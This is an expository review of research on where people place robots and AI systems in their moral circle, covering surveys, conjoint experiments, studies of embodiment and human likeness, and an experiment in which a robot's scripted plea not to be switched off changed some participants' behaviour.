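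Historical texts provide some evidence. In *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2026) studied about 400 million words of American English from a 150-year period. They found that writers associated parties to a conflict with more negative moral words in wartime than in peacetime. The difference was small (0.17 standard deviations across 183 parties). It also measures moral disapproval, which is not quite the same as a loss of concern, because a writer can condemn the Japanese government and still care about children in Tokyo.

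Institutions may also matter. In *Moral Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden surveyed 64,000 people in 60 countries and found tentative evidence that living under democracy makes people more universalist, meaning they favor their own groups less. However, Kirkland and colleagues did not find wider circles among students in richer or more democratic countries. If such conditions mattered a great deal, we would expect at least a small effect even among students.

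Britain banned its slave trade during a long war with France, which also seems to contradict Buchanan and Powell's theory. But a threat probably narrows concern for the people it seems to come from, in this case the French, and need not affect concern for others, such as enslaved Africans. The theory is most convincing in this limited form, as an account of which groups are at risk of losing others' concern and when.

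### What history can predict about a new kind of entity

History gives little reason to assume that any particular new entity will enter the moral circle. The usual examples of slaves, women, animals and rivers were chosen because they got in, at least partly. Estimating the next candidate's chances would also require a list of those that never got in and those that got in but were later excluded, and nobody has compiled one. The time inclusion takes is also hard to predict. Jeremy Bentham asked in 1789 whether animals can suffer, and Britain had an animal cruelty law 33 years later, but Spain still had no great ape law 17 years after a magazine had expected one within a year.

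Success in extending moral concern to one group also does not carry over to others. *The Moral Circle is not a Circle* lists different obstacles for different groups, such as nationalism for distant strangers, diet for farmed animals, and the cold, lifeless feel of software for digital minds. A campaign that persuades people to stop eating pigs might do nothing to make them care about a computer program.

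Some narrower expectations have more support. People's factual beliefs will probably matter a good deal, since gods lost their standing largely when people stopped believing in them. An entity that most people think has no inner life would be in a similar position, even if they are wrong. Protection will also probably come sooner where people have to give up little to provide it. If farmed animals are any guide, people could pass laws against cruelty to a few appealing examples while using billions of others in ways those laws do not cover. People are also likely to show less concern for the new entity if they come to see it as a threat to their safety or jobs, even if they had begun to include it in their moral circle.

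Past routes into the moral circle may not apply to machines. Enslaved people and women argued, organized and sometimes fought for their own inclusion, as in the revolution that ended slavery in Haiti, while animals and rivers depended entirely on human advocates. A machine that produced eloquent arguments for its own rights would fit neither pattern, because listeners could reasonably doubt whether it had a mind. In that case, asking people how they regard machines is likely to be more informative than extrapolating from moral changes since Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807.

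## Where do people place robots and AI systems?

On average, people place robots and AI systems near the outer edge of their moral circles. American adults give a robot puppy or a chatbot somewhat more moral concern than a rock, but less than an ant. They show more concern for an AI system that a survey describes as able to feel, but still want it to have less legal protection than animals or nature.

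### Machines in circle tasks

The Moral Expansiveness Scale (MES) contains no machines, so in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) added "robots" and "artificial intelligence" to a shortened version. They recruited 300 American adults online and analyzed the answers of 283. Participants sorted these two into the usual four zones, along with a family member, a neighbor, a charity worker, a refugee, somebody with a different religion, a murderer, a chimpanzee, a chicken, an apple tree and a coral reef.

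On average, participants placed both machines on the fringes of moral concern, farther from the center than apple trees and murderers. Villains such as murderers had ranked last in Crimston and colleagues' first MES study.

Most participants may have placed the machines outside the moral boundary rather than at its fringes. In that first study, villains averaged 0.37 points on a scale where the fringes are worth 1 point and "outside the moral boundary" is worth 0. If participants judged murderers about as harshly this time, the machines averaged less than 0.37. Since no one can score between 0 and 1, an average that low would mean that more than 60% of people put machines outside the boundary.

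Robots and AI rank low, next to murderers, but people who give more concern to murderers aren't especially likely to give more to robots and AI. Pauketat and Anthis used factor analysis to see which ratings went together. People who gave more concern to murderers also tended to give more to neighbors, refugees and chickens. Ratings of robots and AI had little to do with ratings of those groups. They went together with ratings of apple trees, and with support for treating AI fairly and giving it rights.

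Joshua Rottman and colleagues got a similar result in 2021 with more specific machines. According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, their participants also put a supercomputer, an intelligent robot and a self-driving car on the fringes of the moral circle.

It is unclear what people had in mind during these tasks. Pauketat and Anthis told participants that "robots/AI" meant intelligent entities built by humans, including robots, problem-solving programs and virtual copies of human brains, whether they exist now or only in the future. One participant could have pictured a robot vacuum cleaner and another a digital copy of a dead relative, and the average for "robots" would combine their answers.

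### Named systems compared with animals, a river and a corporation

Ali Ladak and three colleagues avoided that problem in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* by asking about particular products. They surveyed a sample of 975 American adults that matched the national population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant rated 13 entities chosen at random from a list of 14 AI systems and 12 other things. Each entity was shown with a picture and a two-sentence description.

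The moral patiency score is the average of two ratings from 0 to 100, one for how morally wrong it would be to harm the entity and one for how much moral concern it deserves. The table gives the exact average where Ladak and colleagues reported one, and otherwise gives their description or the entity's rank. "Far above" means a gap of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

| Entity | Moral patiency | Comparison |
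|---|---|---|
| Adult human | 95.39 | Highest of all 26 |
| Chimpanzee, cat, chicken, crab | High to very high | Far above every AI system |
| Ant | Lowest of the animals | Far above 12 AI systems, moderately above Jennie and Sophia |
| River | High | Far above every AI system |
| Corporation | Moderate | Far above every AI system |
| Jennie (robot puppy) | 35.92 | Highest of the 14 AI systems |
| Sophia (humanoid robot) | Second among the AI systems | Slightly above Spot and the Tesla |
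| Spot (four-legged industrial robot), Tesla Full Self-Driving car | Third and fourth | Moderately above Roomba, slightly above the nine remaining AI systems |
| ChatGPT, Replika and Wysa (chatbots) | Low | Slightly above Alexa, Siri, AlphaZero and Cicero |
| Alexa and Siri (voice assistants), AlphaZero and Cicero (game players) | Low | Slightly below the chatbots |
| Roomba (robot vacuum cleaner) | 18.41 | Lowest AI system, no clear difference from a hard drive |
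| Rock | 11.74 | Lowest of all 26 |

The two remaining AI systems, the image generator DALL-E and the task-running program AgentGPT, also scored low.

People clearly distinguish between machines. Jennie scored almost twice as high as Roomba. But these differences are small compared with the gap between machines and living things. On a scale from the rock at 0% to the adult human at 100%, Roomba is at about 8% and Jennie at about 29%.

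Participants thought the river had almost no ability to feel, plan or act. They rated most AI systems as no more able to feel than the river and much better at planning, yet still gave the river far more moral concern. Doubts about whether machines can feel therefore can't fully explain their low ranking. People may value the river for what depends on it. Its description mentioned fresh water and ecosystems, while Roomba's mentioned cleaning floors. The river's high ranking resembles the earlier finding that a forest can outrank a chicken.

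A corporation also outranked every AI system. Some participants were probably thinking of the employees who can lose their jobs and the savers who can lose their pensions when a company is harmed, since presumably few people believe that a company itself feels pain.

AI systems ranked much higher when people were asked about responsibility. Ladak and colleagues also asked how wrong it would be for each entity to harm a person, and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. On this measure of moral agency, the Roomba scored about as high as a crab, ChatGPT about as high as a cat, and the Tesla, at 54.58, about as high as a chimpanzee. Several machines ranked above most animals in moral agency, even though every machine ranked below an ant when people were asked what deserved protection.

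Participants rated each system from a picture and two sentences, and many had never heard of some of the systems. Someone who has talked to Replika every evening for a year might rate it differently from someone reading about it for the first time. The study came out in April 2025, so participants rated older versions of systems such as ChatGPT. Their ratings are a good record of how Americans saw those products but a weaker guide to how they see the more capable agents of late 2026.

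### Kinds of AI, real and imagined

The AIMS survey is the Sentience Institute's repeated poll of US adults. In 2023, respondents rated how much moral concern they should show for 11 kinds of machine, on a scale from 1 to 5. Exact digital copies of human brains had the highest average, 3.43. Human-like robots were also near the top, followed by digital copies of animal brains and animal-like robots. AI characters in video games had the lowest average, 2.46.

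Nobody has built a digital copy of a human brain, the kind of AI that ranked first. Respondents may imagine it as a person with memories, friends and a fear of being switched off, and their concern may be more for that person than for a machine. Video game characters are familiar, and many respondents have probably shot hundreds of them in games.

The AIMS results show the order of the machines, but not where the group falls relative to animals or people. The scale has no point for "none", and it lists only machines. A respondent might use the top half for the machines they care about most, without meaning that those machines deserve more concern than a dog. The lowest average, 2.46 for video game characters, is more than a third of the way up the scale. Jennie, a robot puppy and the highest-rated product in Ladak and colleagues' study, came about as far up theirs, but this doesn't mean that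 Americans care as much about video game characters as about robot puppies.

Some of the survey's questions are about all robots and AIs and others are only about sentient ones, and respondents express more concern for the sentient ones. A person can sincerely say that torturing a sentient robot would be wrong and still have no concern for any existing machine, because they believe none is sentient. According to Ladak and colleagues, only 10% of respondents in the same poll believed that ChatGPT was sentient, and 20% believed that at least some existing AI was.

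### Legal protection for sentient AI

In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter asked 1,061 American adults to rate how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of nine groups, and how much it should, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("as much as possible"). One of the groups was AI "capable of feeling pleasure and pain, assuming its existence".

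They also said whether the group includes at least some "persons" whom the law should protect, and whether its members should have standing (the ability to bring a lawsuit) in at least some cases. The last two columns show the percentage who accepted or leaned toward each idea.

| Group | Protection now | Protection wanted | Includes persons | Can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 61.9 | 93.7 | 91% | 91% |
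| Environment | 40.4 | 84.8 | 54% | 61% |
| Animals | 40.8 | 73.0 | 48% | 48% |
| People born in the next 100 years | 34.4 | 70.0 | 64% | 44% |
| People in other countries | 38.6 | 67.8 | 80% | 71% |
| Unions | 50.2 | 67.7 | 75% | 82% |
| People living more than 100 years from now | 24.9 | 63.0 | 62% | 41% |
| Sentient AI | 23.8 | 50.0 | 33% | 35% |
| Corporations | 79.7 | 48.1 | 54% | 67% |

Sentient AI came last on both questions about legal status and second to last on how much protection participants wanted it to have. Only corporations scored lower on protection, by two points, and participants thought corporations already had far more than they should. In Ladak and colleagues' study, the corporation ranked well above every AI system. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because someone who wants the law to be tougher on companies can still think it wrong to harm one. The AI systems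 in Ladak and colleagues' study were also existing products, which few people believe can feel.

The gap between sentient AI and animals is more surprising. Participants were supposed to assume that the AI could feel pleasure and pain, as most people think animals can, yet they wanted 23 points less protection for it. They also wanted much less protection for the AI than for rivers and trees, which presumably feel nothing. If only sentient beings can be wronged, as Singer argues, the AI should get more protection than rivers and trees. Martínez and Winter conclude that ordinary people, like existing law, don't base legal status only on the capacity to feel.

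Alternatively, some participants may not have fully accepted the assumption. Someone convinced that software can never feel may find it hard to imagine otherwise for one question. A rating of 50 could then mean that a feeling machine deserves half the maximum protection, or that it would deserve a great deal but the machine in question probably doesn't feel anything. The survey can't distinguish these opinions. Convincing scientific evidence of feeling in a machine might change the answers of people who hold the second opinion, but would give those who hold the first no reason to change theirs.

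*Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* also suggests that people may see sentient AI as more neglected than other neglected groups, because participants wanted about twice as much protection for it as they thought it had. This argument is weak because sentient AI started from a very low figure, so a small increase was enough to double it. Participants wanted 26 more points for sentient AI, but 32 more for animals and 44 more for the environment. Unions and corporations were the only groups for which they did not want a larger increase than for sentient AI.

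The rating of 23.8 for current protection is odd, since the law can hardly protect something whose existence participants had to assume. Some may have been thinking of laws against damaging property, and others may have guessed a fairly low number because they didn't know. Either way, people don't treat 0 as the natural answer for "none", so 50 out of 100 may represent less support than it seems to.

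Support for legal status has also been low outside the United States. Martínez and Winter cite earlier surveys in Japan, China, Thailand and the United States in which only a minority favored any kind of legal rights for robots.

### Why the answers differ

Taken at face value, these studies variously place machines below murderers, between a rock and an ant, around the middle of a scale, and slightly above corporations. Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the studies' questions.

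Pauketat and Anthis found that people gave more weight to the feelings of future AIs than to those of current ones. They asked the same participants whether each group's feelings were worth the same as human feelings, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("definitely"). The average was 1.92 for AIs that existed in 2021 and much higher, at 3.15, for future AIs, though still below the midpoint of 4. Participants also expected future AIs to have more capacity for emotion, but not much more capacity for thought.

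A question about "AI" with no date or example could therefore get either kind of answer. This would explain much of the gap between the low ratings for named products and the higher ones for sentient AI and digital brains. It also means researchers shouldn't use the ratings for Siri to predict how people would treat a machine they believed could suffer.

**How much people are asked to accept.** Martínez and Winter's participants wanted a moderate amount of protection for sentient AI, but only about a third would let it sue. Gabriel Lima and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2020 when they asked about 11 possible rights for AI. According to Ladak and colleagues' summary, most people weakly supported a right to protection against cruelty and didn't support the other ten. Most people would give up nothing if cruelty to robots were forbidden, while a robot's lawsuit could cost someone money.

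The MES is demanding in this sense because its inner circle includes a personal duty of care. Someone who feels no such duty toward a robot dog could put it outside their circle and still give it 40 out of 100 on a question about harm. Likewise, participants in a circle task put murderers near the edge, but many would probably say that stabbing a murderer is much worse than smashing a Roomba.

A rank depends on what else is on the list. Sentient AI ranked second to last among Martínez and Winter's nine groups, but their list had no rocks, plates or vacuum cleaners that it could have outranked. On Ladak and colleagues' list, it might have ranked above all 14 real AI systems without anybody caring about it more. Among the machines in the AIMS survey, one has to rank first even if people care little about any of them.

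Ratings avoid this problem because participants can give every entity as much concern as they like, but people use sliders imprecisely. The average participant gave a rock almost 12 points out of 100, though hardly anyone can believe it is wrong to harm a rock. Some of the 18 points for Roomba probably reflect the same imprecision. On the MES, the same people could choose a zone that explicitly means no concern. The low placements in circle tasks and the low but positive ratings on sliders may therefore express much the same opinion.

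None of these studies made people choose between a machine and something else. They can show that people have more concern for a crab than for ChatGPT, but not how much anyone would give up to protect either.

Children place robots much closer to humans than adults do. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025) told 116 children aged 4 to 13 about a character called Drew, who was a boy, a robot or a toy bear, depending on the group. In one story somebody pushed Drew to the ground, and in another somebody called him a mean name. The children said whether this hurt Drew and how much, on a scale from 0 (not hurt) to 3 (hurt "a lot"). The researchers then gave the same stories to 156 American adults.

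| Drew is a... | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Boy | 2.78 | 2.27 |
| Robot | 2.40 | 0.76 |
| Toy bear | 2.04 | 0.86 |

Children thought the robot was hurt almost as much as the boy, and the small difference could be due to chance. Adults thought it was hurt about as much as the toy bear. Across the research as a whole, older children's judgments were closer to adults', so attitudes toward robots seem to change as children grow up. This fits the earlier evidence that much of the gap people see between humans and the rest of nature develops during childhood.

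The children's answers call for some caution, because they also thought that name-calling and pushing hurt the toy bear a good deal. Some may have been playing along with a story in which toys have feelings. But they distinguished more clearly between the bear and the robot when asked how much trouble the offender should get into. On the same scale from 0 to 3, they gave 2.58 for hurting the boy, 2.43 for the robot and only 1.56 for the bear. Children who were just playing along would have had little reason to treat the bear so differently from the robot.

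People can object to harming a machine because of its owner or because of what the offender might do next, rather than out of concern for the machine. Half of the moral patiency score in Ladak and colleagues' study comes from the question "How morally wrong would it be for someone to harm this entity?", which doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

Ladak and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but their additional analysis suggests that it probably doesn't explain the results. Ownership alone also seems to add little, since a plate and a hard drive normally belong to somebody, yet both scored very low, even though the description of the hard drive mentioned personal files. Price can't explain the order either, since a Tesla costs far more than a robot puppy but scored lower. The Tesla is a doubtful case, though, because a person who imagines harming a car may also imagine hurting whoever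 is inside it.

Adults in Reinecke and colleagues' study gave a clearer sign that people can condemn an act without thinking it hurt the machine. On the scale from 0 to 3, they rated the robot as 1.5 points less hurt than the boy, but they thought the person who mistreated the robot deserved only about 0.4 points less punishment. Most of that punishment must have been for something other than the robot's pain, such as the offender's bad intentions or damage to someone's property. A researcher who asked these adults only about punishment would have concluded that robots are well inside the moral circle.

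## Does a body or a human likeness earn a machine more concern?

People show more concern for a machine with a body, especially a human-like one, but the machine's behavior can matter more. In the largest experiment on this question, a human-like body made people less willing to see an AI harmed, though whether the AI acted on moral judgments or expressed emotions had a stronger effect. Studies with videos and real robots are less consistent. People generally feel sorrier for a mistreated robot that looks human, but looks made no clear difference when people worked with a robot on a puzzle.

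### Separating one feature from another

Real machines are hard to compare because they differ in several features at once. A humanoid robot may have a face, a voice and a friendly manner, while a robot vacuum cleaner has none of these. If people care more about the humanoid, any of the three could be the reason.

A conjoint experiment can separate the effect of a human-like body from the effects of other features. People choose between descriptions of two AIs whose features vary at random, so the AIs with a human-like body are, on average, as cooperative and talkative as those without one. If people choose the AIs with human-like bodies more often, the body must be the reason.

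*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) used this method with 1,163 American adults. Each participant saw 13 pairs of "artificial beings", which could be robots, computer programs or virtual copies of human brains, and chose which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. For example, one being might have a robot-like body, cooperate a great deal and serve as a subject of scientific experiments, while the other might have a human-like body, cooperate somewhat and provide companionship.

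The experiment covered 11 features, and each participant saw the same seven in every choice. The researchers described only what an observer could notice, such as expressing emotions, because some people think an AI could never feel them. The table shows how much each feature changed an AI's chance of being chosen, with a margin of error of roughly two points.

| Feature | Compared with | Change in percentage points |
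|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | Not at all | Somewhat +11.3, to a great extent +23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | Not at all | Somewhat +10.1, to a great extent +22.1 |
| Recognizes emotions | Not at all | Somewhat +10.9, to a great extent +18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | Not at all | Somewhat +9.9, to a great extent +17.6 |
| Body | No physical body | Robot-like +6.6, human-like +15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | Not at all | Somewhat +6.7, to a great extent +12.2 |
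| Communicates in human language | Not at all | Somewhat +7.0, to a great extent +11.3 |
| Behaves autonomously | Not at all | Somewhat +6.2, to a great extent +10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | Not at all | Somewhat +5.5, to a great extent +9.1 |
| Uses intelligence | Somewhat | To a great extent +8.4 |
| Purpose | Social companionship | Scientific experiments −8.2, work for a business −9.9, entertainment −11.5 |

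Participants always chose one of two AIs, so the average AI had a 50% chance of being chosen. The effects imply that people chose AIs with no body about 43% of the time, those with a robot-like body 49% and those with a human-like body 58%. They also imply that people chose AIs that used no moral judgment about 38% of the time and those that used it a great deal 62%. People had clear preferences, but no single feature decided their choice.

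Moral judgment and emotion expression had the strongest effects, with no clear difference between them. Recognizing emotions, cooperating and having a human-like body came next. The researchers never described an AI as having no intelligence, which is the only reason intelligence looks weak in the table. Going from "somewhat" to "to a great extent" added 8.4 points for intelligence, 7.7 for cooperation and 4.3 for language.

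The ranking depends partly on what participants pictured. A "human-like physical body" could mean a walking mannequin or an android that passes for a person, though "to a great extent" suggests a close likeness. Participants also only read about the bodies, and seeing one might have affected them differently.

"Harm" could also mean different things, such as kicking a robot or deleting a program. Ladak and colleagues asked 20 other people to explain their choices. Their reasons were mostly about the AIs themselves rather than particular harmful acts, and almost half of the people said they had chosen AIs that seemed more human.

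As with any forced choice, the answers also don't show how much anyone cared.

### Why behavior counts for so much

The researchers have interpreted the same answers in two ways. An earlier version of the paper, *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis), compared two theories. The first is that people care about beings that seem to have a mind, especially those that seem able to feel. If so, a machine that tries to avoid damage should receive much more concern, because its behavior suggests pain. Moral judgment should add little concern or even reduce it, because it suggests an agent that can look after itself. In the results, however, moral judgment raised concern more than trying to avoid damage did.

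The second theory is that people care about whatever seems human, including warmth and appearance as well as mental abilities. This explains the results better, since a human-like body raised moral concern for an AI even when the description also covered its emotions and behavior. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each participant saw only seven features and could have used the body to guess at the other four.

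The 2024 paper instead emphasizes that four of the five strongest features involve treating humans well. It suggests that people see AI as a threat to their jobs, identity and even survival, so they give it the most concern only if it shows good intentions. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure how threatened anyone felt. People also give less moral standing to animals they see as harmful, so the preference for well-behaved beings may have little to do with AI in particular. An experiment could test the threat explanation by describing some of the AIs as unable to hurt anyone. If the explanation is right, moral judgment should matter less for those AIs.

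### Mechanical, animal-like and human-like robots

Some experiments show robots to participants instead of describing them. In *Empathizing with robots*, Riek and colleagues had 120 people watch clips online of humans mistreating robots. The four robots ranged from a vacuum cleaner to an adult-sized android. Participants felt more empathy for the human-looking robots than for the mechanical ones. According to *The effect of conversation on altruism*, Riek's team also asked participants which robot they would save in an earthquake, and participants again favored the human-like ones.

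A newer study, *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), used the same approach with 201 people. Each watched someone mistreat a spider-like robot, a two-legged robot or a humanoid, then answered questions about anger and about how close they would be willing to get to the robot. The study links whether people care to how human the robot seems, and it links how they reason about the abuse to their moral values.

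Animal-like robots attract sympathy too. In *I saw it on YouTube*, Küster and colleagues describe the outcry over videos of people kicking Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. One viewer felt sorry for it because it "looked so dog-like". In their own experiment, people thought it more wrong to harm a humanoid robot than an animal-like one. But when Americans rated named products, a robot puppy scored slightly above a humanoid, so neither form consistently ranks higher.

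These studies all isolate appearance less cleanly than a conjoint experiment isolates a described feature, because an android and a vacuum cleaner also differ in size, movement and price. People may also see the same act differently depending on the machine, since pushing an android resembles assaulting a person but pushing a vacuum cleaner is ordinary use.

In another experiment, Sari Nijssen and colleagues asked people whether they would sacrifice a human, a humanoid robot or a machine-like robot to save a group of injured people. They also varied the story people read about the robot. LMU's *Robot saved, people take the hit* reports that people were less willing to sacrifice a robot the more human the researchers made it seem. Later papers disagree about the role of looks. The 2024 conjoint paper cites the study as evidence that people protect human-looking robots, while Schömbs, Klein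 and Roesler (2023), in *Feeling with a robot*, write that the human-like descriptions mattered regardless of appearance. Nijssen has said that looks matter more to adults than to children. According to IO+'s *A ‘sweet’ robot?*, children were more willing to share stickers with a robot they thought behaved like a human, however it looked.

Schömbs and colleagues studied a more ordinary situation, since few people will see someone beat a robot. They had 180 people in Germany solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, following a robot's instructions on video. Half worked with Pepper, a humanoid with a head and arms, and half with Panda, an industrial robot arm. Participants could then sign a petition to get the robot a new sensor, write in its guestbook or simply finish.

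| Measure | Pepper (humanoid) | Panda (robot arm) |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy for the robot (0 to 4) | 2.05 | 1.87 |
| Signed the petition or guestbook | 59 of 90 | 52 of 90 |
| Perceived competence (0 to 100) | 69 | 78 |

Only the difference in competence was statistically significant, and it favored the arm. Reading a personal story about the robot rather than a technical description made no clear difference to participants' empathy or choices either. Looks may still matter, since the gap in empathy was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and a study of this size would miss a true effect that small more often than not. But the result suggests that looks have a modest effect on empathy when nothing bad happens to the robot.

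People can also become attached to machines that look nothing like humans. Schömbs and colleagues quote a bomb disposal technician who named a robot Elly and coaxed it along with "C'mon honey", and a robot vacuum owner who could not imagine life without it and called it "my BABY". These anecdotes don't show how common such feelings are. Perhaps months of working or living with a machine can make up for its lack of human likeness.

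### A robot in the room

Physical presence may matter as well as shape. In a 2015 experiment, Stela Seo and colleagues had people play Sudoku with a small humanoid robot that later lost its memory. The researchers reported in Robohub's *Would you feel sorry for a simulated robot?* that people felt about 10% more empathy for a real robot than for a simulated one with the same look, voice and lines.

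The experiment had only 39 participants. On a scale from 24 to 120, empathy averaged 66 for the physical robot, 55 for an on-screen version and 56 for a version that a see-through display added to the room. The simulated robots also took up less of people's view and made no motor noise, so physical presence was not the only difference.

Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020), in *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, tested whether results from online studies hold when the robot is physically there. They first showed 62 people online a video of NAO, a small humanoid robot, playing the Tower of Hanoi. In one version, NAO waved, nodded, looked at its partner and said "we". In the other, it pointed at the pegs and looked only at the game. People who saw the sociable version thought the robot had more of a mind, rating it 2.39 on average on a five-point scale, against 1.79 among those who saw the other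 version.

The researchers then had 99 students in Sweden play the game with NAO in person. The robot's sociable behavior no longer clearly affected how much mind they saw in it (2.50 against 2.31). Moral concern was also about the same, averaging 5.08 for the sociable robot and 5.17 for the other. Telling students beforehand that the robot had more or less of a mind did not change their concern either.

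Wallkötter and colleagues tentatively suggest that any one feature of a robot matters less in person because people have so much else to notice. Their caution is justified, because when they compared the online and in-person results directly, the difference in the effect of behavior could have been due to chance. They also measured moral concern only in person, so the study doesn't show that an effect on concern disappeared. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that ratings of a short video predict how people will treat a robot in front of them.

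Students who saw NAO as more human-like reported more moral concern for it, with a fairly strong correlation of .60. This fits a distinction in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* between the human features that designers build into a robot and the human qualities that people attribute to it. If a designer programs a robot to nod, some people will see a friendly companion and others a nodding machine. The correlation doesn't show which came first, since people who already care about a robot may be more likely to see it as human-like.

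A body can also affect how people react to a machine's behavior. *The effect of anime character’s facial expressions and eye blinking* describes an experiment in which people judged cooperative agents more favorably, and selfish agents more harshly, when the agents had no body. If this holds more widely, behavior could affect people's judgments of chatbots more than their judgments of robots.

### When human likeness backfires

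Making a machine more human-like can also put people off. People like robots more as they come to resemble humans, but liking drops sharply when the resemblance is nearly complete, an effect called the uncanny valley. *Gendered anthropomorphism in human–robot interaction* cites research in which photorealistic robot faces caused more discomfort than machine-like ones.

The pattern doesn't appear in every study. *I Can See It in Your Eyes* tested a mechanical robot, a human-like one and a blend of the two. Participants saw the human-like robot as the most human, but their discomfort and sense of threat did not vary as expected. This was a weak test, because the blend was meant to be eerie but people saw it as no more human than the mechanical robot. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* adds that researchers lack a good supply of shared robot images and videos for repeating experiments.

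People can also find a robot eerie and still feel moral concern for it. A museum visitor may find a lifelike robot creepy and keep away from it, but still object when a teenager slaps it. The robots in Riek and colleagues' study included an android, and people still felt more empathy for the human-looking ones. Most research on the uncanny valley measures liking or discomfort, so it is only indirect evidence of whom people include in the moral circle.

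The same caution applies to the "uncanny valley of mind", the term *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots* uses for the finding that people can like robots less when the robots have sophisticated mental abilities. Earlier research also found that robots seem creepier when people see emotion in them. Yet in the conjoint experiment, expressing emotions was one of the features that most increased moral concern. These findings are compatible if people can be disturbed by an emotional machine and still think it wrong to harm it.

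A machine that resembles people may also threaten their sense that humans are special. In a study by Jakub Złotowski and colleagues, summarized in the 2024 conjoint paper, people felt more negative about dealing with autonomous robots than with non-autonomous ones, partly because the autonomous robots seemed to threaten jobs and human uniqueness. But Ladak and colleagues found that people considered it more wrong to harm an AI that was more autonomous, which is another sign that unease and moral concern can go together.

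The threat may depend on looks and ability together. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes an experiment in which people watched mock interviews with either a very human-like robot or one that did not look human. A narrator said either that the robot had various mental and physical abilities or that it surpassed humans in them. People felt threatened by the human-like robot only when told that it outperformed humans.

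The conjoint results are averages over many combinations of features, so they could hide an effect of this kind. A human-like body might raise moral concern for a household robot with modest abilities but do little for a machine that is better than its owner at everything. This possibility matters more as AI improves. Testing it would require an experiment that varied appearance and ability together and asked about moral concern as well as threat.

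### Chatbots and voices without bodies

Many older robots could say little beyond a script, so people had to judge them largely by their looks and movements. Modern chatbots have no body, but they can converse fluently and appear to recognize and express emotions. In the conjoint results, expressing emotions strongly added 22.1 points over expressing none, while a human-like body added 15.9 points over no body. This suggests that an expressive AI with no body would earn slightly more concern than an expressionless human-like robot, if the two were otherwise alike.

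When people rated real products in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, they gave more moral concern to a robot puppy than to ChatGPT, which they rated about as able to feel pleasure and pain as a rock. ChatGPT's fluent language evidently did not convince them that it had any inner experience. But ChatGPT ranked above the Roomba, so a body may help mainly when it makes a machine resemble a living thing.

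A voice alone doesn't seem to earn a machine more concern either. Alexa and Siri scored slightly below the chatbots, though these products also differ in what they can do.

In *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs*, Darwesh, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared a Pepper robot with a voice chatbot that ran the same language model, GPT-4o. Sixty people each talked to one of the two about Katie Banks, a fictional young woman in financial trouble, and then said how many hours they would volunteer to help her. The average was 3.7 hours with the robot and 3.8 with the chatbot. An empathetic tone made no clear difference, and people found the robot and the chatbot about equally likeable.

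The study measured help for Katie rather than concern for the machine, so it doesn't contradict Seo and colleagues' finding that people feel more for a physical robot. It also had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect. But it suggests that when a machine can hold a conversation, adding a body may change people's reactions less than the older robot studies imply.

Other evidence suggests that a body may matter. In *Self-experienced empathetic behaviour patterns in medical students during virtual patient encounters*, students practiced on an AI-driven robot patient and on a text-based one. They described the text version as game-like and abstract, and the robot as closer to a person. But the robot also had a voice and facial expressions, and some students mentioned its worried face and tone, so a talking face on a screen might have had much the same effect.

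Long-term users can feel obligations toward a machine that has no body. Ladak and colleagues cite research in which users of Replika, a companion chatbot, felt guilty about causing its "death" by deleting the app, or about not giving it enough emotional support. These users chose to have an AI companion, so they may not be typical.

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that designers should build AI systems that evoke reactions suited to their real moral status. A human-like shell on a machine that feels nothing could lead people to waste care on it. Conversely, if a program that could suffer were moved from a human-like robot to a server, it might still suffer, but people would probably worry about it less.

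## Do signs of emotion and pain make people spare a machine?

Signs of distress make some people spare a machine, but most go ahead anyway, especially when an experimenter tells them to. In the clearest experiment, about three in ten people left a robot on after it begged them not to switch it off, while almost everyone switched off a silent one. Distress can also make people hesitate, but this is harder to interpret because they may pause out of concern for the machine, surprise, or unease about what they are doing.

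### Switching off a robot that objects

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all of them students in Germany, spend about ten minutes with the small humanoid robot Nao, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A researcher then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot said "Please do not switch me off!" and that it was scared of the dark to a randomly chosen half of the participants, and stayed silent with the rest.

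Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who didn't hear it. The difference is 28 percentage points (95% confidence interval: about 13 to 42), so the plea clearly changed what some people did.

The plea also slowed down the people who did switch the robot off, but mainly in one of two groups. The robot was chatty with half the participants, telling jokes and saying it looked forward to its birthday, and businesslike with the rest. The table shows the average number of seconds people waited after the plea ended before trying to switch the robot off. It excludes people who left the robot on.

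| Robot's earlier manner | After a plea | No plea |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| Businesslike | 14.4 | 4.3 |

Horstmann and colleagues had expected people to hesitate most over the chatty robot. They suggest that an emotional outburst from a businesslike robot contradicted people's impression of it, so people needed time to make sense of the outburst. Times in that group had a standard deviation of 15.4 seconds, so a few very slow people probably raised the 14.4-second average.

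The 14 people who left the robot on could each give more than one reason. Eight said they felt sorry for it, and six said they did not want to act against its will. Three said they had a free choice, two wanted to see whether it would keep interacting, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised.

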